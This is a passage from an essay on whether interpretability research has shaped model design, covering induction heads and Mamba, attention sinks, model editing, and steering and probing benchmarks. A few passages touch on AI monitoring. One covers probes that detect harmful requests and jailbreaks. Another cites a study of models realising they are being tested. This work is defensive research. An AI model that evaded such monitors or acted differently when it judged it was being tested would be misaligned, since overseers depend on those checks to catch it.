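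The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for that kind of research, responded to Hindsight's early results by commissioning *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968). The study examined the events that led to five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation. About 70% of those events were "nonmission" research, which scientists did without a particular application in mind. All five innovations began with such research.

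The usual explanation is that the studies looked back over different periods. Hindsight looked back only to the end of the Second World War, about twenty years before the systems it examined. TRACES had no such limit, and its history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of its nonmission events happened more than twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented events.

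But the time window explains only part of the disagreement. Suppose TRACES had 100 events, of which 70 were nonmission research, 20 mission-oriented research and 10 development. A twenty-year limit would leave 21 nonmission events, about 12 mission-oriented ones and at most 10 development ones. Nonmission research would still make up about half of the remaining events, far more than 0.3%.

The rest of the gap must come from what the researchers chose to study and count. Hindsight's teams counted only what a new system had and its predecessor lacked, so they left out anything both systems relied on. An engineer's daily use of Newton's laws, for example, did not count as an event. The teams also gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted as much as a small improvement to a component. Project Hindsight's final report acknowledges some of these limits. It describes the education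 of engineers as a major benefit of undirected research and warns readers not to take the findings as a verdict on fundamental science.

The same choices affect any history of an interpretability finding. A historian who looks back only a short way will credit the engineers who took the last step, while one who looks back further will credit whoever first noticed something similar. Both studies also started from successes, as did Potts's examples of research that proved useful later. The three cases below do too, so they can show how a finding reaches a design but not how often this happens.

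Five questions help in judging each case. Did the finding come before the design? Do the designers credit the finding? Does a specific feature of the design follow from it? Does the system get worse without that feature? Does the feature have another plausible origin? If it does, the designers might well have built the same thing without the finding.

### Induction heads and state-space models

An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it scores that position and all earlier ones, then copies information mostly from those with high scores. An induction head uses this ability to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a model reads these tokens, in which "Brindle" is an invented brand:

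Brindle | kettle | leaks | . | Brindle

The likely next token is "kettle". The model can't have memorised the phrase in training, so it has to get the answer from the text in front of it. Two heads in different layers do this together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "kettle" now carries a trace of "Brindle".
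2. In a later layer, at the second "Brindle", the induction head gives a high score to any position that carries a trace of "Brindle". That position is "kettle".
3. The induction head copies "kettle" to the current position, which makes "kettle" a more likely prediction.

Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism in 2021. The next year, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that it might explain most in-context learning, which they measured by how much earlier text improves a model's predictions. They found that in-context learning improves abruptly early in training, just as induction heads form. Disabling the heads sharply reduced in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

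When Orgad and colleagues say that induction heads directly influenced Mamba, they mean its selective state updates. They argue that traditional state-space models had no comparable mechanism. A state-space model replaces attention with a memory of fixed size. Leaving out a few details, each layer computes

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ

yₜ = C·hₜ

Here *x* is the current input, *h* is the memory and *y* is the output. The computation this requires grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. But in older models A, B and C were the same for every token, so the layer wrote "kettle" into memory in the same way as a full stop and could not selectively keep one over the other.

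#### H3

This line of work first drew on the finding a year before Mamba. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues asked why state-space models were worse than transformers at language. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. One, named after induction heads, required a model to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. An existing state-space model scored about 36% on this task, while attention scored 100%.

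They then designed a new layer, H3, to supply what was missing. As *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these architectures, describes it, H3 combines a short window over recent tokens with a second layer that carries information across the whole sequence, and joins them by multiplication. In simplified form:

output = q × memory(shift(k) × v)

In the kettle example, the shift delays "Brindle" by one step so that it lines up with "kettle". The product of the two goes into memory. When "Brindle" appears again as *q*, the final multiplication retrieves "kettle". An induction head follows the same steps but uses attention to carry them out.

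H3 solved the task completely and came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The finding came first, its discoverers get credit, and the shift follows closely from the task.

H3 has other possible origins, though. The multiplications come from linear attention, an earlier approximation of attention that takes less computation. In the other artificial task, associative recall, a model must return the value paired with a given key. Researchers had used a version of this task since at least 2014, long before the discovery of induction heads. The existing model already scored 86% on it, against 100% for attention. Guessing would score 25% on associative recall and 5% on the induction task, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the induction task made the weakness much more obvious. Fu and colleagues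 would probably have found the problem anyway, but perhaps later.

#### Mamba

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made B, C and a step size Δ depend on the current token. Δ controls how strongly the layer updates its memory. With this mechanism, which they call selection, a Mamba layer can store "kettle" and ignore the full stop.

Their text supports part of the claim. They write that they built on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads", and cite Olsson and colleagues for the importance of induction heads. They use both tasks throughout their explanation of why fixed parameters fail. In selective copying, a model has to remember certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. This task is a variant of an older copying task and was not derived from induction heads.

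But the Mamba paper uses "induction heads" as the name of a task. Nothing in its selection mechanism imitates a previous-token head or the search for a matching position, and selective copying alone would have exposed the same weakness. The paper traces the way Δ depends on the input to the gates of recurrent neural networks, which have controlled what a network remembers since the 1990s. It also calls selection "quite natural" and notes that a 2020 paper had already let Δ vary over time.

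Their account also suggests why nobody had gone further. Input-dependent parameters prevent a computer from processing a whole sequence at once as a convolution, which fixed parameters allow. Selection became practical only after Gu and Dao wrote an algorithm that used the fast parts of a graphics processor's memory. If speed was the main obstacle, a finding about transformers could hardly have removed it.

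Selection clearly matters. In a test on models of about 350 million weights, perplexity fell from 10.93 with fixed parameters to 8.71 when Δ, B and C all depended on the input. Mamba also learned the induction task on sequences of 256 tokens and then solved it on sequences of a million. These results justify using selection but don't show where the idea came from.

Later analysis links the induction head to a different part of Mamba, its short convolution. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared the circuits that Mamba and a transformer use for induction and concluded that both follow the same algorithm. The transformer uses a previous-token head, while Mamba uses the convolution to merge neighbouring tokens before they enter memory. Gu and Dao explain that Mamba's block simplifies H3's, which had a similar convolution that its designers described as a shift. The convolution therefore seems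 to have reached Mamba through H3. Orgad and colleagues instead credit the induction-head finding with Mamba's selective updates, but the evidence for that link is weaker.

Mamba doesn't handle repetition exactly as a transformer does. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs a longer context than a transformer does before induction emerges, because its memory builds up gradually. The evidence is that Mamba's internal states are similar at matching positions in repeated text, which is only a correlation.

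The word "directly" suits H3 better than Mamba. The finding helped specify a component of H3, while in Mamba it served as a test and as one of two motivating examples for an idea that had several other sources. Because companies now use Mamba layers in released models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, this still counts as a contribution to engineering, but a smaller one than Orgad and colleagues suggest.

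### Attention sinks

Many attention heads in language models give most of their attention to the first token of a text, even when that token is a meaningless marker. The reason lies in softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores into weights:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights always add up to 1, so a head that attends to mentions of refunds must still put all its attention somewhere when the text contains none. Models learn to put the surplus where it does little harm. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it, and models learn to give it a value that adds almost nothing to the output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

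#### StreamingLLM

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues encountered attention sinks while working on an engineering problem. A chatbot stores information about every token it has read, and in a long conversation this fills the computer's memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens saves memory, but *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) showed that models collapse as soon as the first tokens are dropped. For Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, perplexity on a long book was 5,158 with only recent tokens, compared with 5.40 when the first four tokens were kept along with the latest 1,020.

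For example, suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and three others a score of 0. Since exp(5) is about 148, the first token receives 98% of the attention and each of the others 0.7%. If the system deletes the first token, the other three split the attention equally, at 33% each. The head now copies about fifty times as much information from each of them as before.

The content of the first tokens hardly matters. Perplexity rose only to 5.60 when Xiao and colleagues replaced all four with line breaks. This supports the explanation, because perplexity should have risen much more if the model relied on the content of those tokens.

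Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens in memory. It let existing models process four million tokens without their performance collapsing, and ran up to 22 times as fast as a method that recomputed the recent window for each new token. It deletes the middle of the conversation, so it doesn't give the model a longer memory.

Xiao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch with a special token whose only purpose was to serve as a sink. They then deleted old tokens as before and measured perplexity:

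| Initial tokens kept | Ordinary model | Model with a trained sink token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.87 | 1,235 |
| One | 18.49 | 18.01 |
| Four | 18.05 | 18.02 |

With the trained sink, one token was enough. But the ordinary model did practically as well with four, so the benefit was mostly tidiness.

#### Learned sinks in gpt-oss

OpenAI went a step further in gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released in August 2025. Each attention head has a learned number *b* in the denominator:

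weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

The weights of the real tokens can now add up to less than 1. In the example above, a *b* of 5 would take the place of the first token, and the other three would get 2% of the attention between them. No token has to serve as a sink, which is useful in gpt-oss because half of its layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens and so can't attend to the start of a long text.

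The influence is unusually easy to document. The model card compares the learned number to attention sinks and "off-by-one" attention, cites the sources of both, and explains that the number lets a head attend to no tokens. The feature is also hard to make sense of without knowing that heads need a way to do nothing.

OpenAI published no comparison with a version without learned sinks. Xiaomi did when it used them in MiMo-V2-Flash, a December 2025 model that also has many layers with a 128-token window. In Xiaomi's tests, models with such short windows did worse than models with ordinary attention if they had no learned sinks, and about as well if they had them. So learned sinks matter, at least in designs of this kind.

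It is still unclear who should get the credit. Evan Miller proposed "off-by-one" attention in a blog post two months before the StreamingLLM paper. He suggested adding 1 to the denominator, which is the same as fixing *b* at 0. Miller was responding to *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), by Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort at Qualcomm. They wanted to store models with fewer bits, but very large activations got in the way. They traced these activations to heads that had learned to do almost nothing.

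None of these people were mainly trying to explain models. If the history begins in 2023, engineers investigated a fault and fixed it, and interpretability research as a field gets little credit. But in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark and colleagues had already found that heads in the middle layers of BERT gave over half their attention to a separator token. They suggested that this let a head do nothing, and checked that changing the attention to that token had little effect on the output. That was interpretability research by any definition, so, as with Hindsight and TRACES, how much credit the field gets depends on how far back the history goes.

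Even on the longer view, the engineers might not have needed the 2019 paper. Deleting the first tokens raised perplexity a thousandfold, and anyone who saw that would have looked for the cause. The case shows that an explanation of a model's internal behaviour led to a better design, but it is weaker evidence that a separate field has to supply such explanations in advance.

#### Qwen's gated attention

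The team behind Alibaba's Qwen models removed sinks by another route. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues compared about 30 ways of adding gates to attention. The best one multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token:

output = sigmoid(W·x) × attention output

A head with nothing to contribute can now close its gate, so it no longer needs a sink. In a model with 15 billion weights, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. The gate made a much larger difference after the researchers extended the models to texts of 128,000 tokens. The score on a test of long-context skills was about 59 with the gate and 32 without it.

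Qiu and colleagues found the gate by trying many variants and measuring which worked best, and brought in sinks only when they explained the result. The finding about sinks was therefore closer to a justification for the design than an input to it, so this isn't a clear second success for that finding. Qiu and colleagues also attribute the gains partly to the extra non-linearity that a gate provides, which has nothing to do with sinks, so the improvement in perplexity doesn't measure the value of removing them.

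However, the finding could have led to the gate. Bondarenko and colleagues had proposed gated attention in 2023 to let heads do nothing without producing huge activations. Someone who took their explanation seriously could have skipped much of the search. Their tests used models far smaller than Qwen's, which may be why the gate took two years and a large search to reach a major language model.

Adoption has been quick since then. The Qwen team put gated attention into Qwen3-Next in September 2025 and kept it in Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Arcee, a US company with no connection to Qwen, lists it as a feature of Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights released in early 2026. Adoption by another company is better evidence than adoption by the inventors, who have an interest in their own method.

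### Feed-forward layers as memories, and model editing

In the third case, researchers drew two ideas from interpretability research, and only one held up. One was Geva and colleagues' view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories. The other was that researchers can use an experiment called causal tracing to find which layer stores a given fact.

#### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". The experiment has three runs:

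1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record all its activations.
2. They add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle". The model no longer knows what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the original activations at one layer and one token. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carry information that the model needs for the answer.

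Across a thousand facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject in one middle layer recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of the feed-forward layers around that point recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject.

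Their editing method, ROME, changes one matrix *W* in such a layer so that the subject's key *k* retrieves the new value *v*. The change is

W′ = W + (v − W·k)·uᵀ / (uᵀ·k)

The vector *u* is computed from *k* and the keys the layer usually receives, to change other facts as little as possible. Multiplying *W′* by *k* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly *v*. The model now completes the sentence with, say, "Paris".

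MEMIT extends this to many facts at once by spreading the change over several layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. MEMIT scored 85.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of whether edits worked, carried over to paraphrases and left related facts unchanged. ROME scored about 50, because so many successive changes to one layer damaged the model.

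Meng and colleagues cite Geva's paper for the memory view. Orgad and colleagues say cautiously that the paper "directionally motivated" later work on locating and editing knowledge. That caution is justified, because the method has another origin. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), published several months before Geva's paper, David Bau and colleagues treated a layer of an image generator as a memory and edited it with a change of the same mathematical form. Bau is also an author of the ROME paper. Geva's work gave the ROME team a reason to try its existing technique on feed-forward layers in language models.

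#### Does tracing show where to edit?

Causal tracing was supposed to identify which layer to edit to change a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Tracing locates different facts at different layers. If it locates one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 15, editing each fact at its own layer should work better than editing it at the other's.

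They traced several hundred facts in GPT-J and edited each one at many different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. With ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised the figure to 94.8%. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13.

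So some layers are better to edit than others, but they are mostly the same for every fact. An engineer can find them by trying each layer on a few examples, without tracing.

Hase and colleagues then looked for versions of the task that tracing might predict better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The best result came from a task that closely resembles causal tracing, in which the edited model has to produce the right answer from a noisy subject. Even there, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

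The result fits the way layers add to the residual stream, which is a running sum. Even if a fact enters that sum mainly at layer 15, an edit at layer 5 can change the answer by changing the information that later layers receive. The best place to override a fact may therefore differ from the place where the model stores it.

#### Replies

ROME uses the same layer for every fact, so tracing only had to find a good region for the model as a whole. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing works for individual facts, which is more than ROME needs. But if tracing guides only one choice per model, trial and error can make that choice just as well.

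The tracing may also have been inaccurate. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that researchers can locate different components depending on whether they corrupt the subject with noise or swap it for another name. A better version of tracing might therefore predict editing success better. Hase and colleagues' results count against causal tracing as Meng and colleagues used it, but they don't rule out other ways of locating facts.

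The best counterexample so far locates facts differently and tests edits more strictly. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Guo, Syed and colleagues, used earlier circuit analysis to identify the feed-forward layers that look up a subject's attributes, and trained only those layers to change or forget facts. These edits held up better than edits elsewhere when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the old fact into the model. Edits to components chosen by a method like causal tracing did not have this advantage. Hase and colleagues measured immediate success, which may be too easy to achieve. If an edit at almost any layer can change the next word, localisation can't help much with that, but it might help the change last.

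*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) raised the reverse problem. Earlier researchers had linked certain attention heads to truthfulness, but Wang and Veitch found that well-chosen edits to random heads could be just as effective. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited heads are the right ones. This matters for ROME too, because people have often taken its success as confirmation of the tracing results.

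#### Editing in 2025 and 2026

The memory view continues to produce new methods. One of them, AlphaEdit, addresses the damage that edits do to other facts. Fang and colleagues restrict the change Δ to directions that satisfy

Δ·K₀ = 0

where the columns of *K₀* are keys for knowledge that should stay the same. The edited layer then gives the same output as before for all of those keys. They report that this improves most methods of the ROME type by over a third on average. Nobody would write down that condition without thinking of the layer as a store of keys and values, so here the view does real work in the design.

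But editing methods do much worse in realistic tests than in the evaluations that made them look successful. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) points out that many evaluations fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and checked whether it predicted the next token. A model that would have gone wrong at the first word still got credit for the rest. Many evaluations also stopped the output at the length of the right answer, which hid any later contradictions. When the edited models had to answer questions on their own, success fell from a reported 96.8% to 38.5%. The methods also failed after about 1,000 sequential edits, far fewer than a company would need to keep a model up to date.

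Orgad and colleagues use editing as a leading example of actionable work, but they concede that such targeted repairs are "not yet fully practical".

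## Tests against simpler methods

Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing with trying each layer in turn, and found that it added almost nothing to model editing. If they had compared it only with other ways of locating facts, one method would still have ranked first and might have been mistaken for a good guide to editing.

Comparing interpretability methods with each other doesn't show whether they work better than simpler methods, which is what critics ask. For example, *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers a model's answers towards the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills that teachers use. On the level "understand", its method scores 0.950 out of 2, while two other steering methods score 0.907 and 0.752. These scores are useful to someone who has already decided to steer, but not to the retailer with the mislabelled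 refund reviews, who still has to choose between steering, a better prompt and fine-tuning.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the retailer's engineers build a steering vector from 500 labelled reviews and compare it with a prompt that somebody wrote in five minutes. If the vector performs better, the reason may be the labels rather than the method. Whoever writes the prompt should therefore have the same 500 reviews for testing and revising it. Some methods, such as sparse autoencoders, can work without labels, so it also helps to repeat the comparison with fewer labels and see whether the methods' ranking changes.

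Tuning can distort a result just as much. If the engineers try 20 versions of a new method on the same 100 test reviews, and each version's true accuracy is 80%, they can expect the best one to score about 87% through luck alone. They should choose the version on one set of reviews and report its accuracy on another, and they should try as many versions of the simpler method.

Computing costs are harder to equalise, because a sparse autoencoder is expensive to train but can be used for many purposes. One that costs $20,000 works out at $10 per question if engineers use it for 2,000 questions, but $20,000 if they use it for only one. A probe for that one question might cost a few cents. A fair study reports both the initial cost and the cost of each use.

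The engineers also need to know what else changed. A steering vector that corrects every refund review but turns some genuine complaints positive may be worse than no correction. Orgad and colleagues ask that effects leave other capabilities intact and that results hold across settings and random seeds. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) adds that all the tests should use one fixed configuration. Otherwise researchers can use a strong setting to show control and a weak one to show that nothing else broke, even if no single setting does both.

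### AxBench

The best-known comparison of this kind is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark co-authored by Christopher Potts, who defends the field against its sceptics. *AxBench* takes 500 concepts from the descriptions attached to sparse autoencoder features and tests methods on two Google models, the versions of Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. In the steering test, a method has to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. In the detection test, the method has to identify whether a text contains the concept.

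For steering, another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings *c*, *i* and *f*:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Suppose the concept is refunds and the instruction asks for three tips for a job interview. Increasing the steering strength might produce these answers:

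| Steering (illustrative) | Answer | Ratings c, i, f | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | three good tips, no refunds | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Moderate | three good tips, one with a forced remark about refunds | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Strong | "refund your refund refund" | 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

With the harmonic mean, an answer earns credit only if it passes all three tests. An ordinary mean would give 1.33 to a method that did nothing. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept using five instructions and scored it on five others.

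The averages over both models, with two layers in each, were:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a form of representation finetuning | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA, fine-tuning with small added matrices | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a simpler relative of LoReFT | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
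| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labels | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. AUC is the probability that a method gives a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. AUC is the same calculation as the Citation Success Index, applied to texts instead of papers.

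If every successful answer scored 1.5 and every other answer 0, prompting would succeed about 60% of the time and the sparse autoencoder about 11%. Better tuning alone is unlikely to close a gap that large. The methods also rank very differently in the two columns. A linear probe ranks near the top for detection but near the bottom for steering, so a direction that lets researchers read a concept may work poorly for inserting it.

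Some sparse autoencoder features have misleading descriptions, which put the method at a disadvantage. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature, the method's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score didn't improve. Misleading descriptions therefore explain much of the method's loss to simpler methods in detection, but apparently not in steering.

The steering test suits prompting very well because companies train chat models to follow instructions, and each concept comes with a description that can go straight into a prompt. Prompting also gained the most from the larger Gemma model, where it scored about 1.07 and LoReFT only 0.77. On the smaller one, both scored about 0.71. Engineers can take advantage of instruction-following in practice too, so the comparison is fair, but it covers only one task. The retailer wants the model to stop treating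 refunds as complaints, and a method that is bad at inserting refunds into interview tips might still be good at that.

### Attempts to close the gap

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They matched sparse autoencoder features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (around 0.6 on the larger model). According to the subtitle, sparse autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines, but prompting still did better.

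The improvement comes partly from how the concepts and features were chosen. Wu and colleagues fixed the concept first and then needed a feature for it, as an engineer with a specific fault would. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for features and concepts that fit each other and discarded the rest. They showed that some features steer well, but an engineer can't count on finding one for the concept a job requires. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than in AxBench, which suggests that the concepts were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier concepts don't fully explain the improvement, because their features came close to prompting on the concept rating alone.

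They also blame AxBench for using one steering strength for every feature, but AxBench describes choosing a strength for each concept, so this can't explain the difference. Their doubts about the judge are more convincing. They found answers that clearly matched the concept but scored 0 for it. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher scores than the language model judge on some ratings, though there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

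Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tried to learn from prompting. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the prompt that had produced it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The differences were large on some words and almost zero on others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere, so they replaced it with

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

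Here *z* is the steering direction, and the model's activations *h* determine how strongly to apply it to each word. They train *w*, *b* and *z* to imitate prompting, and can leave out the cases where the prompt failed. They report that this beats earlier steering methods and compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

This is a good example of internal analysis improving a tool. The practical gain is less clear, because the method needs a working prompt to imitate. An engineer who already has such a prompt will want another reason to use steering, such as protection against users who try to override the prompt.

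Newer AxBench scores are hard to compare with the original ones. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a "shift adapter" and a LoRA for each of 500 AxBench concepts on the smaller Gemma. The shift adapter scored 0.867 and the LoRA 0.914. In the original table, LoRA scored about 0.64 on that model, below prompting at 0.71. The two set-ups may differ in several ways, but the 0.27 difference between the LoRA scores is more than three times prompting's original lead over LoRA. Anyone who claims to have beaten fine-tuning on AxBench should therefore report how well they tuned the fine-tuning baseline.

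The margins also depend on how strictly a test counts side effects. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored its results on 50 concepts and three models, keeping only concepts for which every method met a minimum score for fluency and instruction following. Its own method ranked first at every usable minimum (above 1.6, no concept passed for all the methods). But its lead shrank from 186 percentage points to 46 when the minimum rose from 1.0 to 1.5, because the methods that steered most strongly lost the most.

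As of late 2026, trained steering methods match or nearly match fine-tuning, and at least one reportedly matches prompting. Sparse autoencoders have improved a lot from a very low score but still perform worse than prompting. No single comparison covers all of these methods on the same concepts with equal tuning.

### Representation finetuning

LoReFT, which came second in AxBench, is probably the best example of an interpretability idea that became a competitive tool. Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as an alternative to LoRA. It leaves the weights alone and trains a small change to the activations:

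h′ = h + Rᵀ(W·h + b − R·h)

*R* picks out a few directions, and *R·h* is the activations' current position along them. *W·h + b* is a position, learned in training, that works better for the task. The formula moves the activations to that position and leaves all other directions unchanged.

Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability findings inspired the method, and the mathematics supports them. To find out where a model stores a variable, Geiger and colleagues had replaced its activations along a few directions with those from another input *s*:

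h′ = h + Rᵀ(R·s − R·h)

LoReFT uses the same formula but replaces the second input with a learned target. This counts as design input under the test of removing the finding, because without the earlier experiment it would be hard to explain why the method has this form. Engineers might still have found something similar, since they had been inserting small trainable modules between layers for years.

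In the 2024 experiments, LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA, and did better on commonsense questions but worse on arithmetic. LoReFT's inventors also built AxBench, so its second place there would be stronger evidence if others repeated the result. But they also reported that prompting, which they did not invent, did better than LoReFT.

### Sparse autoencoders as probes

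Sparse autoencoders should be better suited to detection. If they split activations into meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of those concepts should need less data and be more robust than one that uses every number in the layer. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They used activations from the larger Gemma and repeated the main results on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

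For each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, ranging from logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum, to small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who already had the five standard methods would gain by adding sparse autoencoder probes as a sixth. On each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded how it did on new data, first without sparse autoencoder probes among the options and then with them. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test. It avoids making sparse autoencoders look good simply by trying many of them and reporting the winner on each task.

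With plenty of clean data, the procedure picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the average because the method that scores best on validation data sometimes does worse on new data.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder, expecting sparse autoencoders to gain an advantage. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the examples, and corrupted up to half of the labels. On average, sparse autoencoders brought no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions. For the noisy labels, they compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, because corrupted validation data isn't reliable for choosing a method.

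Sparse autoencoders also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the texts it was based on but too broad as a general description of what the feature detects.

Researchers at Anthropic earlier reported a small advantage for sparse autoencoder probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a weak baseline may explain it. When their sparse autoencoder probes could use every word of a text and the standard probes only the last, the sparse autoencoders won on 19.6% of tasks. Adding a probe that reads the whole text to the standard methods reduced this to 8.7%. In a companion post, *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "were initially tricked by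 promising results" until they found a strong baseline.

Across eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, performance on this task trended only slightly upward, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. Two years of work had produced little measurable gain, though a much better design could still appear.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on one task with obvious practical value, detecting users who want a chatbot to help them do harm. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests to the larger Gemma. Some requests contained jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training, and others merely looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful prompt. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that were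 not in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on new ones. Probes that used a single sparse autoencoder feature were much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the probes did well on familiar requests but noticeably worse on new ones. The team had predicted that these probes would do better than the linear probe on new requests, because they used a few meaningful concepts instead of a mixture of everything in the layer.

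The team tested whether poor training data explained the gap by training the sparse autoencoders further on real chatbot conversations, which closed about half of it. They also trained linear probes on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered AUC by at most 0.0024 on familiar requests but by about 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones, apparently because the reconstruction had lost information needed mainly for unfamiliar cases.

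Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and other groups' published negative results on probing, steering and unlearning. They thought the field had invested too much in the method, though they didn't conclude that it was useless. In their view, such a large investment made sense only if sparse autoencoders were going to transform interpretability.

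By December, the team had extended the lesson to the rest of its work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing research on measurable tasks connected to safety goals. As one example, he cited an Anthropic study of whether a model realises it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

### Why a tool might lose

A sparse autoencoder could perform worse than a linear probe because it found the wrong concepts, or because the right concepts don't help with the task. The first problem is a fault in the tool, while the second would affect any method of the same kind.

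Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made this objection in the discussion of the DeepMind results. He thinks even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not give probes that generalise better, because a probe that uses few concepts isn't necessarily more robust. He sees the experiment as less a test of sparse autoencoders than of whether understanding helps with this kind of classification. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and say they are now much less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

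The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) helps to separate the two explanations. It tests whether methods find the right parts of a model on tasks where researchers have a specific hypothesis about the computation. Half of the benchmark covers circuits, the components a behaviour needs, and the other half covers causal variables, the intermediate results a model keeps during its computation.

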